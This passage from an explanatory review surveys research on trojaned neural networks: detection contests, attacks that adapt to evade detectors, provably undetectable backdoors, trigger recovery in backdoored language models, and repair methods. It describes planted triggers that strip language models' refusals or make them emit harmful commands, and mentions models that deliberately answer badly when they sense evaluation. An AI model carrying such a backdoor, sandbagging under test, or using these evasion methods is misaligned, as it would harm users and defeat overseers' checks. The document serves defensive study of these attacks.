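Entrants had all 1,000 unlabelled networks, and the rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) allowed clustering and pseudo-labelling. In pseudo-labelling, a team runs its old detector on the new networks and labels, say, the 100 most suspicious as trojaned and the 100 least suspicious as clean. It then retrains the detector on these guesses. If most of them are right, the detector adapts to the new insertion procedure without any labels from the organisers. According to the challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page, teams also had five scored submissions, which they could use to check whether a change had helped.

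Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the teams that scored 100% did any of this. If they did, a carmaker with one suspect classifier could not use their approach, because it would need a large batch of classifiers from the same contractor, some trojaned and some clean.

The new networks also classified the same digit images as the old ones, and the organisers drew the triggers and target answers from the same distribution as before. The main difference was how the trojans were inserted. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe NJUST's method, so it is hard to judge how large that difference was.

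### Catching up or refitting

Mazeika and colleagues find the results encouraging for defenders. A new detector may still find a trojan that evades today's detectors, and the success of weight analysis suggests to them that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large trace in the weights. An optimist might go further and say that defenders can eventually detect any attack that stays fixed. A sceptic would answer that each new detector is only fitted to the latest insertion procedure and will fail when the procedure changes again.

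The detection track's results fit either view, because its training and test networks came from the same procedure. The final round's results are harder for the sceptic to explain. Exness scored 99.98% on the organisers' trojans and 99.7% on NJUST's. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the detection track covered four image collections and the final round only one. But if the detector had relied on quirks of the organisers' procedure, its score should have fallen sharply, unless pseudo-labelling compensated. In TrojAI's round 13, where the triggers changed too, weight analysis did much worse.

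Still, a claim about any fixed attack goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from two evasive methods and only one test across procedures, all on small digit classifiers. The evaders also had to reach an attack success rate of 97%, which a real attacker may not need. They were trying to beat MNTD and two simple scores, not a detector that analyzes the weights. After the evaders beat existing detectors, the detection teams beat trojans that had already been built, and the contest ended before anyone could build new ones against the detectors that scored 100%.

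### Giving each side another turn

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) let the attacker and detector adapt to each other over 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker trains trojaned networks to classify ordinary inputs correctly, respond to the trigger, and fool a copy of the detector. The detector then retrains on those networks. Sahabandu and colleagues tested this process against MNTD on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands, with two kinds of trigger for each, making eight settings.

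Against ordinary trojans, MNTD's AUROC was between 94% and 100%. When the attacker had the last turn, the AUROC was 0% in seven of the eight settings and 4% in the other. When the detector had the last turn, it was between 62% and 88% in seven settings and 28% in the other.

A detector with an AUROC of 0% separates trojaned networks from clean ones completely but ranks them in the wrong order. The zeros, like the low scores in the evasion track, therefore don't show that the trojans are well concealed. The attack works in practice because a buyer has no reason to reverse the ranking, but the trojaned networks are still very different from the clean ones. That is probably why retraining MNTD helps so much. Retraining does not restore the detector's original performance, however, and the buyer would need examples of the new trojans to do it.

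Evasion also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean inputs in some settings. Accuracy fell from 83% to about 75% on spoken commands and from 48% to between 43% and 45% on images in 100 classes. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might become suspicious. On handwritten digits there was almost no loss.

Sahabandu and colleagues also prove that at the optimal solution of their game, trojaned and clean networks have the same output distribution on the detector's random inputs. A detector that sees only those outputs could then do no better than guess. Their experiments must not have reached this solution, since the retrained detector usually did better than guessing. The proof does not cover detectors that examine weights, so it does not conflict with the 100% scores of 2022.

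They tested three other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, and none had an AUROC above 67% on the new trojans. But in these tests they also changed the trigger so that it moved every class to the next one, instead of sending all inputs to a single class. The three detectors were not designed for that, so the low scores mix the effect of evasive training with the effect of a different kind of trojan.

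Later work has followed the same pattern. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to particular defences weaken several methods for spotting triggered inputs, and proposes a new defence in response. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a detector that examines the final layer, but says that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could easily evade it, though doing so would somewhat reduce the network's performance. Defenders would then have to inspect other layers.

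### Trojans that provably escape detection

For some trojans, defenders may never get their turn. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, warn that without proofs, research on evasion can become a cat-and-mouse game, and they set out to prove that certain trojans are undetectable. Their definition compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's version of it. Let $D$ be any program that examines a network and outputs 1 if it suspects a trojan. The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$, the difference

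$$\left|\Pr[D(\text{honest network}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{trojaned network}) = 1]\right|$$

is negligibly small. An efficient detector would then have an AUROC of almost exactly 50%, and no amount of new training data would help.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what $D$ may see. The black-box result covers every kind of classifier, but $D$ can only give the network inputs and observe its outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the classifier misbehaves only when the input contains a valid one. Finding even one input that exposes the change is as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. But they do not try to hide the check, and a buyer who inspected the network's internals might notice it.

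In the white-box result, $D$ sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it covers far fewer networks. The main example is a classifier with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

The input is $x$, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ turns the sum into one of two answers. An honest trainer draws the numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but replaces the random draw with numbers that only look random. Telling these numbers from random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar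 construction for another type of network with one hidden layer.

The white-box proof does not contradict the perfect scores, because it does not cover deep networks in which every layer was trained, such as the digit classifiers in the 2022 final round or a typical sign classifier. The proof rules out a detector that works on every network, while the contest shows that detection was possible for one family of networks and trojans. An undetectable trojan can still do harm, but it is not necessarily permanent. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a trojan without finding it.

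The white-box trojan also gives its owner less of an advantage than one might expect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the secret key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results from a small implementation. With better settings, the real key reversed more than 99% of the classifier's answers, but a random fake key reversed about half, so an outsider could probably change most answers by trying a few random keys.

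Collins and colleagues needed only ordinary scientific software, and their six statistical tests found no sign of the trojan. But this is weak evidence that the trojan is undetectable, because the tests also found no difference between two separately made clean networks. Collins and colleagues say that their networks, with at most 128 inputs, may be too small for the cryptographic guarantee to be meaningful. They did not try a detector that chooses its inputs based on the network's earlier outputs.

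Later work has extended the theory to more realistic models, with limitations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider class of networks, including language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the cryptographic tools it uses are far from practical, and that even networks without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a weak signal along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that no efficient program can find such a direction in otherwise random data.

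Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs, no test can separate honest from trojaned networks with an advantage larger than roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is small when the layer compresses its input heavily. But the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The trojan is also unusual in that it lets its owner change an input greatly while the output hardly moves, so it could hide a difference between two images but would not turn "stop" into "speed limit".

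These results show that defenders cannot count on always catching up with attackers, though none shows that an attacker could plant an undetectable ordinary trojan in an ordinary deep network.

### Repairs against an attacker who knows them

An attacker can prepare for a repair method in the same way as for a detector. Suppose the carmaker announces that it retrains every classifier it buys for an hour on clean photographs. The contractor can run the same retraining before delivery and adjust the trojan until the yellow square still works afterward. Even if the carmaker's method had earlier cut the ASR from 98% to 2% on a set of contest networks, that result would no longer be a good guide to how well the method repairs the contractor's classifier.

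A judge should therefore ask what the people who planted the trojans knew about the repair method. If they knew nothing, its score may not hold against attackers who know how it works. Someone else should then get the finished method and enough time to build trojans against it, with minimum levels of ASR and clean accuracy as in the evasion track. The repair's developers should run it on these trojans without changing it. If they improve the method afterwards, the attackers should get another turn, because the old score was for a different repair.

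## Whether a diagnosis finds the trigger that was planted

Unlike a blind repair, a diagnosed repair can fail by targeting the wrong flaw. If the carmaker decides that a grey smudge makes its classifier misread stop signs, it will train the classifier to ignore smudges, which may do nothing about the yellow square. Some contests asked entrants for the trigger, and others published the triggers afterwards, so we can compare what entrants found with what the organisers planted.

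### The target and the trigger in the 2022 Challenge

In the two diagnosis tracks of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants were much better at naming the trigger's target answer than at locating the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues report these results:

| Entry | Target answer correct | Overlap with the true trigger area |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
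| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6% | 5.5% |

The overlap figure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one of the areas}}$$

Suppose the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square, and an entrant marks a square of the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The squares share 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU is 16/56, or 28.6%, almost exactly the winning score. Marking an entire 32-by-32 picture would score 36/1,024, or 3.5%.

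An IoU of 28% is therefore better than it sounds. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the winner's predictions overlapped the true trigger most of the time, so the average does not come from a few perfect predictions and many complete misses.

The target label is probably easier to identify than the trigger because there are few possible labels, between 10 and 100 in these datasets. In trigger inversion, the patch found for the correct label only has to score better than the patches for the other labels, and it can do so even if it is in the wrong part of the image.

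The organisers had also made the trigger easier to identify than it might be in practice. Mazeika and colleagues point out that planting one trigger can accidentally create others, in which case no single area is correct. The organisers reduced this problem by training for specificity, as described earlier. Even a perfect entry would have given only the trigger's position and shape, and a repairer would also need its pattern of coloured pixels to reproduce it.

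### Inputs that work without being the trigger

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew the targets from the start and still did not find the planted triggers. Each language model had ten planted triggers for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an innocent sentence about investing in Magic Leap makes the model output a command that alters a computer's system files. Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original model without the trojans, and had to supply triggers for the other 80 targets.

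Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. One measured whether the submitted triggers worked: the organisers ran the model on each and compared its output with the target. The other, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. Both used BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target, recall was

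$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

where $Y$ is the set of ten planted triggers and $X$ the set of submitted ones. The formula takes the closest submission to each planted trigger and averages the similarities. A recall of 0.16 therefore does not mean that a team found 16% of the triggers. A team could get it from scattered matching phrases without finding any.

The winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. According to Maloyan and colleagues, sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. The three baseline methods almost never produced the targets, scoring 0.03 to 0.056, yet their recall was 0.105 to 0.131. The winning entry was therefore far better than the baselines at producing the targets but only slightly better at recovering the planted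 triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won the track for the smaller model, say that no participant identified the intended triggers.

Their team used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a form of trigger inversion for text. GCG starts with a string of tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would make the target more likely. It tries a sample of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The procedure does not favour the attacker's wording over any other string that works.

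Straznickas and colleagues also started the GCG search at the planted triggers. In the final version of the smaller model, only about 33% of the triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby. It moved away from the rest to strings that made the target even more likely. In the development version, only 5.5% were local optima, probably because the organisers had given only the final model extra training to resist such searches.

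### Unlearning the wrong input

Suppose the carmaker's search finds a grey smudge that makes the classifier label 96% of stop signs "speed limit". The carmaker adds the smudge to new photographs, labels them "stop" and retrains the classifier until the smudge works only 1% of the time. If the smudge and the yellow square depended on the same internal features, the retraining may have weakened the trojan too. But if the smudge exploited a weakness that clean networks also have, the square may still work 95% of the time.

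The carmaker would measure the same result in both cases, but a contest organiser could rerun the planted trigger and see the difference. The fall in success on the recovered input is evidence that the training worked on that input. A judge should ask for the result on the planted trigger separately.

Related inputs may share a mechanism. Straznickas and colleagues found that GCG often reached a working trigger for one target much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a different target, sometimes in one to three steps. They speculate that the model had developed some internal structure connecting its trojans. A repair aimed at this structure might remove triggers that nobody had found, but the researchers did not establish what the structure was or try to repair it.

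### Five language models with secret strings

The language-model contest at SaTML 2024 scored submitted strings by how harmful they made a model's answers, not by how closely they resembled the planted triggers. Rando and colleagues report that the organisers added each string to the end of 2,300 private test questions, and a separate model rated the safety of the answers, with lower numbers for more harmful ones. The organisers averaged the ratings for each of the five models and added the averages. The total was 12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the 12 submissions, from the team TML, reached −33.4, and Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7.

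Since the organisers published both the planted and the submitted strings, the successful ones can be checked against the originals:

| Model | No string | Planted string | Best submitted string | Resemblance to the planted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | None obvious |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Shares a run of punctuation |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | Shares the fragment "L4bb" |
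| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | No token in common |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | Lacks only the final exclamation mark |

On model 4, Mitka found the planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. TML's string for that model shared no token with it but scored better, so the contest ranked a different trigger above the correct one. Rando and colleagues describe this as the only submission to beat a planted string, though their leaderboard lists another team that did so on the same model, with a score of −6.0. Model 1 is more worrying for repair because the best submission worked well, but the planted string was much stronger and looked nothing like it.

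The top two teams came close to several planted strings by comparing the five models. Each model stores an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. All five models started from the same original model, so the teams expected the embeddings of a model's own trigger tokens to have changed unusually much.

TML compared each model with the other four and kept the tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons. That left between 33 and 62 tokens for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1, out of about 32,000. The team then swapped tokens at random and kept any change that made the answers more harmful. Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way and filled gaps by hand. For model 5, the ranking gave "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing".

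For model 4, TML instead used gradients to search for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, and found a string that worked but didn't resemble the trigger. Comparing models had pointed towards what the attacker planted, but a buyer with a single suspect model could not make that comparison. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that they poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for this attack.

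### Triggers that people can recognise

In the image contest at SaTML 2024, four of the 12 published trojans were triggered by a patch, four by a visual style, such as a jellybean texture, and four by a natural object, such as a fork. Casper and colleagues showed each entry's pictures or captions to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. An entry by Yun and colleagues set a new record.

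The four secret trojans were a better test of diagnosis, because naming a trigger with no list is much harder than choosing from eight options. Their triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun and colleagues identified all four, as did Angus Nicolson. Two other entries identified three, and one identified only the spoon. A strong trojan is not necessarily easy to diagnose. The secret trojans were fairly weak, with attack success rates between 18% and 40%. The style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images, yet Casper and colleagues found that they remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be poor at showing styles, or that people may find such triggers too hard to interpret.

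Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method tested how much each of many named concepts affected the network's answers, then picked out those that mattered to the trojaned network but not to the clean one. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong answer, and looked at which classes the trojaned network confused more than a clean network did. As with the language models, having a reference helped entrants distinguish the trojan from weaknesses that clean networks also have.

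### Looking for the trojan inside the network

A diagnosis could also identify the mechanism inside the network that produces the trojan's behaviour. TrojAI's evaluators tried this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If one stood for the trojan, a repairer might be able to disable that feature.

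The evaluators took one clean and one trojaned question-answering model. The trojaned model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared anywhere in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features at each of the 12 layers, and some features seemed to track ideas such as quantity or relative time. They collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained "talkative" as a harmless comparison, and ordinary passages. They recorded the active features only at neutral words, such as years and city names, to avoid measuring differences in subject matter.

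The evaluators compared the sets of active features using IoU, this time counting shared features instead of pixels. If the autoencoder had found a trojan feature, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the trojaned model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. The overlap was lower in several layers of the trojaned model, but it was also lower when they compared harmless passages with one another, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan.

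This negative result comes from only two models, and the evaluators caution that it does not rule out such features. Sparse autoencoders are difficult to train, and the evaluators suggest using more knowledge of the trojan during training. That would help researchers understand a known trojan, but a buyer usually lacks that knowledge. The linear probes discussed earlier have the same limitation, because fitting them required triggered examples.

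*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports more success with language models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. Its autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features in the residual stream did suppress the switch. A repairer who knew the trigger and disabled only the feature that responded to it most clearly might therefore leave the trojan working.

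### A known goal and an unknown trigger

A defender who knows what the attacker wants might be able to work backwards to the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored language models. In some, the trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers can often represent refusal as a direction in a model's activations, which they find by comparing activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. One might expect a trigger that switches off refusal to act along this direction.

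The refusal direction did not help much in finding the planted trigger. In Hughes, Xing and colleagues' accompanying post, its size was nearly the same in the backdoored and clean versions of four of the six models. The researchers also changed GCG to reward strings that pushed the model away from refusal. The new strings were better at getting harmful answers, but neither version of GCG recovered the planted trigger. Both found general jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's refusals without using the trojan. Many inputs can reduce refusal, so measuring refusal does not identify the input the attacker chose.

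Hughes and colleagues did better by testing candidates directly. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by ASR. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they already knew the trigger, included it among the candidates, and tested it in the position used in training. A defender could run the same test for a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but not for a phrase of unknown length. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the attacker's answer, so even ranking first was no evidence that a candidate was the planted trigger.

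Another method measured how strongly each candidate disconnected the model's refusal from the weights that normally produce it. Hughes and colleagues report that, combined with a measure of refusal, this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with GCG's 0% is not quite fair, because this method scanned a list of candidates while GCG had to build its own strings. Still, the comparison suggests that a trigger and a jailbreak with the same effect can work differently inside the model, and a repairer needs to tell them apart.

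### Triggers recovered from leaked text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on language models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. It collects strings that recur in the output and tests fragments of them for signs of a trigger, such as an unusually predictable answer. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target.

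Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false positives on 13 clean ones. The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because altered versions often work too. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

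These variations make detection easier, since one recovered fragment is enough to reject a model, but they complicate repair. A repair has to stop the full trigger and all its working variants, including those the scanner never produced. In a *ToxScreen* model trained on phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the trojan, with an ASR of up to 97%. Training that model to ignore one name would not show that the trojan had been repaired.

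Leaked text is less useful when the trigger is a broad idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the trojan. The sampling was simpler than what Bullwinkel and colleagues use, so this was not a full test of their scanner.

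*ContextBench* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with models that deliberately answer badly when a prompt suggests that someone is evaluating them. A search for prompts that caused wrong answers did not find the evaluation theme. Guided by a probe trained on examples of the trigger, the search found prompts much closer to that theme, and these caused bad answers nearly every time. But a defender who had such examples would already know most of what a diagnosis should reveal.

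### The right trigger in the wrong place

Khilar's method recovers part of a trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. Like Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, it subtracts the original model's weights, then measures how strongly the remaining changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others anyway, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

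Khilar fixed the method in advance and recovered an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two small model families. Recovering the exact token is much better evidence of a correct diagnosis than finding an input that merely produces the target. However, the method needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned ones, and an attacker who knows about it can train the trojan to keep the trigger's score down. When Khilar tried this on two trigger designs, recovery fell from two out of two to none, while the trojans still worked every time.

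Khilar also restored all the weights that revealed the trigger to their original values, to test whether they were responsible for the trojan. The attack success rate was still 97%, so resetting those weights as a repair would have left the trojan almost intact, even though the trigger had been identified correctly.

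## What each repair method changes and what it assumes about the flaw

Khilar's failed reset showed that even someone who knows the trigger may not know which weights to change. Most repair methods rely on some general property of planted trojans, such as the use of neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle, and don't search for the trigger. They can fail on any trojan that lacks the property.

### Retraining on clean data

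Fine-tuning on clean examples, the simplest blind repair, changes the network's weights slightly but keeps its design. It works only if the weights behind the trojan change along with the others.

The update rule for the final layer, given earlier, suggests two reasons why fine-tuning on clean photographs may not change the weights enough. Each row of weights changes in proportion to $(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$, the error in the network's answer times the features that reach the layer. First, if the classifier already gives "stop" a probability of 0.999 on a clean stop sign, the error is 0.001 and the weights hardly move. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the basic limitation of fine-tuning. Second, a feature in $z$ that responds only to the yellow square is zero on every clean photograph, so this rule never changes the weights attached to it.

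Fine-tuning also alters earlier layers, so it sometimes works anyway. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on a ten-class photograph classifier with a small patch as the trigger. Using clean data equal to 5% of the training set, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to an average of 10% over ten trials. With 1%, the average was 22% and the standard deviation was 25 percentage points, so the results varied widely between trials.

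Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can be a new network, but in neural attention distillation (NAD), the version most often used for comparison, it is the trojaned network itself. The defender makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the trojaned network on clean data. The student then trains on the same data, with an extra penalty whenever its attention maps differ from the teacher's. These maps summarise where in the picture a layer responds most strongly. NAD can only help if fine-tuning has already weakened the trojan in the teacher, and it needs a fair amount of clean data. Zhu and colleagues score a repair by subtracting ASR from clean accuracy, both measured after the repair, and dividing by clean accuracy before it. On traffic signs, NAD scored 90% with clean data equal to 10% of the training set, 59% with 1% and 21% with 0.1%.

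### Making the network forget

Zhu and colleagues' own method, SEAM (selective amnesia), avoids the problem of small errors by first making the network's errors large. The defender trains the network on clean photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels, drawing new ones for each pass through the data. With 20 kinds of sign, this stage ends once accuracy falls below 10%. The defender then trains the network on the correct labels until its accuracy recovers.

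The wrong labels mainly disrupt the layers near the output. Earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, stay much as they were, so the network can relearn its ordinary task from very little data. This second stage should not rebuild the trojan, since it includes no photographs that contain a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit". The method therefore assumes that the trojan and the ordinary task share the late layers.

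SEAM's tests included image and text networks from TrojAI rounds 3 to 7, where it had only a handful of clean examples per class. Its average scores were between 88% and 93%, compared with 63% to 73% for fine-pruning and 53% to 67% for unlearning a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse. It took less than a minute per network, while the other two took at least half an hour. SEAM doesn't learn from trojaned networks, so it cannot memorise an insertion procedure, although someone still has to choose its thresholds and amounts of data. It may also need more work in other settings; *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes having to adapt it for a detector with only two classes.

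SEAM did worse on trojans designed to blend in. One attack trains the network so that triggered inputs produce nearly the same internal states as ordinary ones. After SEAM, its attack success rate was still about 22%, compared with 7% to 9% for another stealthy attack under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues also expect SEAM to fail if the attacker keeps the trojan in a separate network that takes over when the trigger appears, though a buyer could probably spot the unusual architecture.

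ETF-FT, the method of Gu and colleagues, disrupts the last layer more directly. It starts from a known regularity called neural collapse. If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data, the last layer's rows of weights, one per class, become equal in length and point as far away from one another as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two rows approaches

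$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For four classes, the rows point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). A trojan that sends every kind of input to one class should break this symmetry, and Gu and colleagues found that the target class's row was shorter than the others. This is compatible with Fields and colleagues' finding that the target's row has an unusually high average, because a row of small positive weights can have a higher average than a row of large weights that cancel out.

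To repair a network, the defender replaces its last layer with a randomly oriented equiangular tight frame (ETF), freezes that layer, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. On the patch trojan that was hard to remove with plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate after repair was 3% when using 5% of the data and 4% when using 1%.

Gu and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and plants the trojan in a network whose last layer is already a frozen ETF. The ASR before repair was 91%, somewhat lower than in similar tests, which they take as support for their theory that trojans and neural collapse are incompatible. The repair then cut the ASR to 3%. Restoring symmetry cannot explain this drop, because the last layer was already perfectly symmetric. A likelier explanation is that the new layer points in different directions, so the rest of the network has to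 relearn how its features lead to answers, using only clean photographs. That would make ETF-FT similar to SEAM.

### Removing or retraining suspect parts

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. It deletes the least active neurons first and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, since a defender cannot measure the attack success rate. It then fine-tunes the remaining network. The pruning step assumes that the trojan has its own neurons, which stay inactive until the trigger appears.

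Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of three trojans from earlier papers. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most four percentage points, the ASR dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, where the trigger was a Post-it note. The ASR dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and a network with little spare capacity might not be able to lose so many.

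Liu and colleagues then defeated their own pruning step with a trojan that uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. Fine-tuning counters this trojan because training on clean photographs changes the neurons that respond to them, including those the trojan uses. In some cases, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%. But they designed this attack against pruning alone, so the result is little evidence of how the combined method would perform against an attacker who also prepares for fine-tuning.

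Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights, rather than the least active ones. To identify them, the defender searches for the small weight changes that most damage the network's answers. The method assumes that the trojan's neurons are more sensitive than the others. If an attacker spread the trojan over many neurons of normal sensitivity, the defender would find little to remove.

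To unlearn a recovered trigger, the defender retrains the network on correctly labelled photographs that carry the reconstructed patch, as in the diagnosed repair from the grey-smudge example. Some versions also prune the neurons that the patch activates. The network's errors on the patched photographs are large and come from the flaw itself, provided that the patch uses the same mechanism as the attacker's trigger.

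Gu and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same trojans. One of the attacks, TrojanNN, designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons in an existing network. The Gotham filter trigger alters the entire image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair using an amount of clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Method | Patch trigger | TrojanNN | TrojanNN, vision transformer | Gotham filter |
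|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 3% | 100% | 25% |
| Distillation (NAD) | 2% | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| Unlearning (Neural Cleanse) | 1% | 41% | 2% | 70% |
| ETF-FT | 3% | 0% | 11% | 15% |

No method does well in every column. NAD's 4% for the filter is misleading, because the repair also cut clean accuracy from 94% to 29%. Neural Cleanse was the best method for the patch and the worst for the filter, as expected from a search that favours small patches. Its 41% average for TrojanNN has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points over ten trials. A spread that wide would result if the repair worked almost perfectly in about six trials and did almost nothing in the other four. The average doesn't show that a repair that relies on a diagnosis can depend entirely on whether the diagnosis succeeded.

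There are two reasons to be cautious about the third column. Gu and colleagues adapted methods designed for other architectures to the transformer with only light tuning, and they say several might do better if adapted more carefully. Also, all the trojans in the table were inserted by poisoning 10% of the training data in the same ten-class photo dataset, so they differ in trigger and architecture but in little else about how they were inserted.

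### Repairs that learn from known trojans

The methods described so far rely on their designers' theories of how trojans work. A repair method can also learn from networks whose trojans are known, as TrojAI's detectors did. The clearest example of this approach is Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), which the research institute SRI developed for TrojAI.

PSMA leaves the suspect network's weights unchanged and adds a second network that runs alongside it. For each photograph, the second network receives the suspect network's activations for that photograph and for a set of reference photographs. One version of PSMA decides whether to reject the photograph. The other produces corrected activations, which the suspect network uses to compute its answer. If a stop sign has a yellow square, the corrected activations should lead to "stop".

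Huster and colleagues sorted weights because neurons have no natural order. PSMA's design instead guarantees that reordering the neurons only reorders the corrections in the same way, and that the order of the reference photographs has no effect. The second network can therefore learn from many classifiers at once.

SRI trained it on 288 sign classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. Half had trojans with patch triggers, and the training used up to 20 clean and 20 triggered photographs per classifier. TrojAI's final report gives these results for the June 2024 repair round, with 300 reference photographs for PSMA:

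| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
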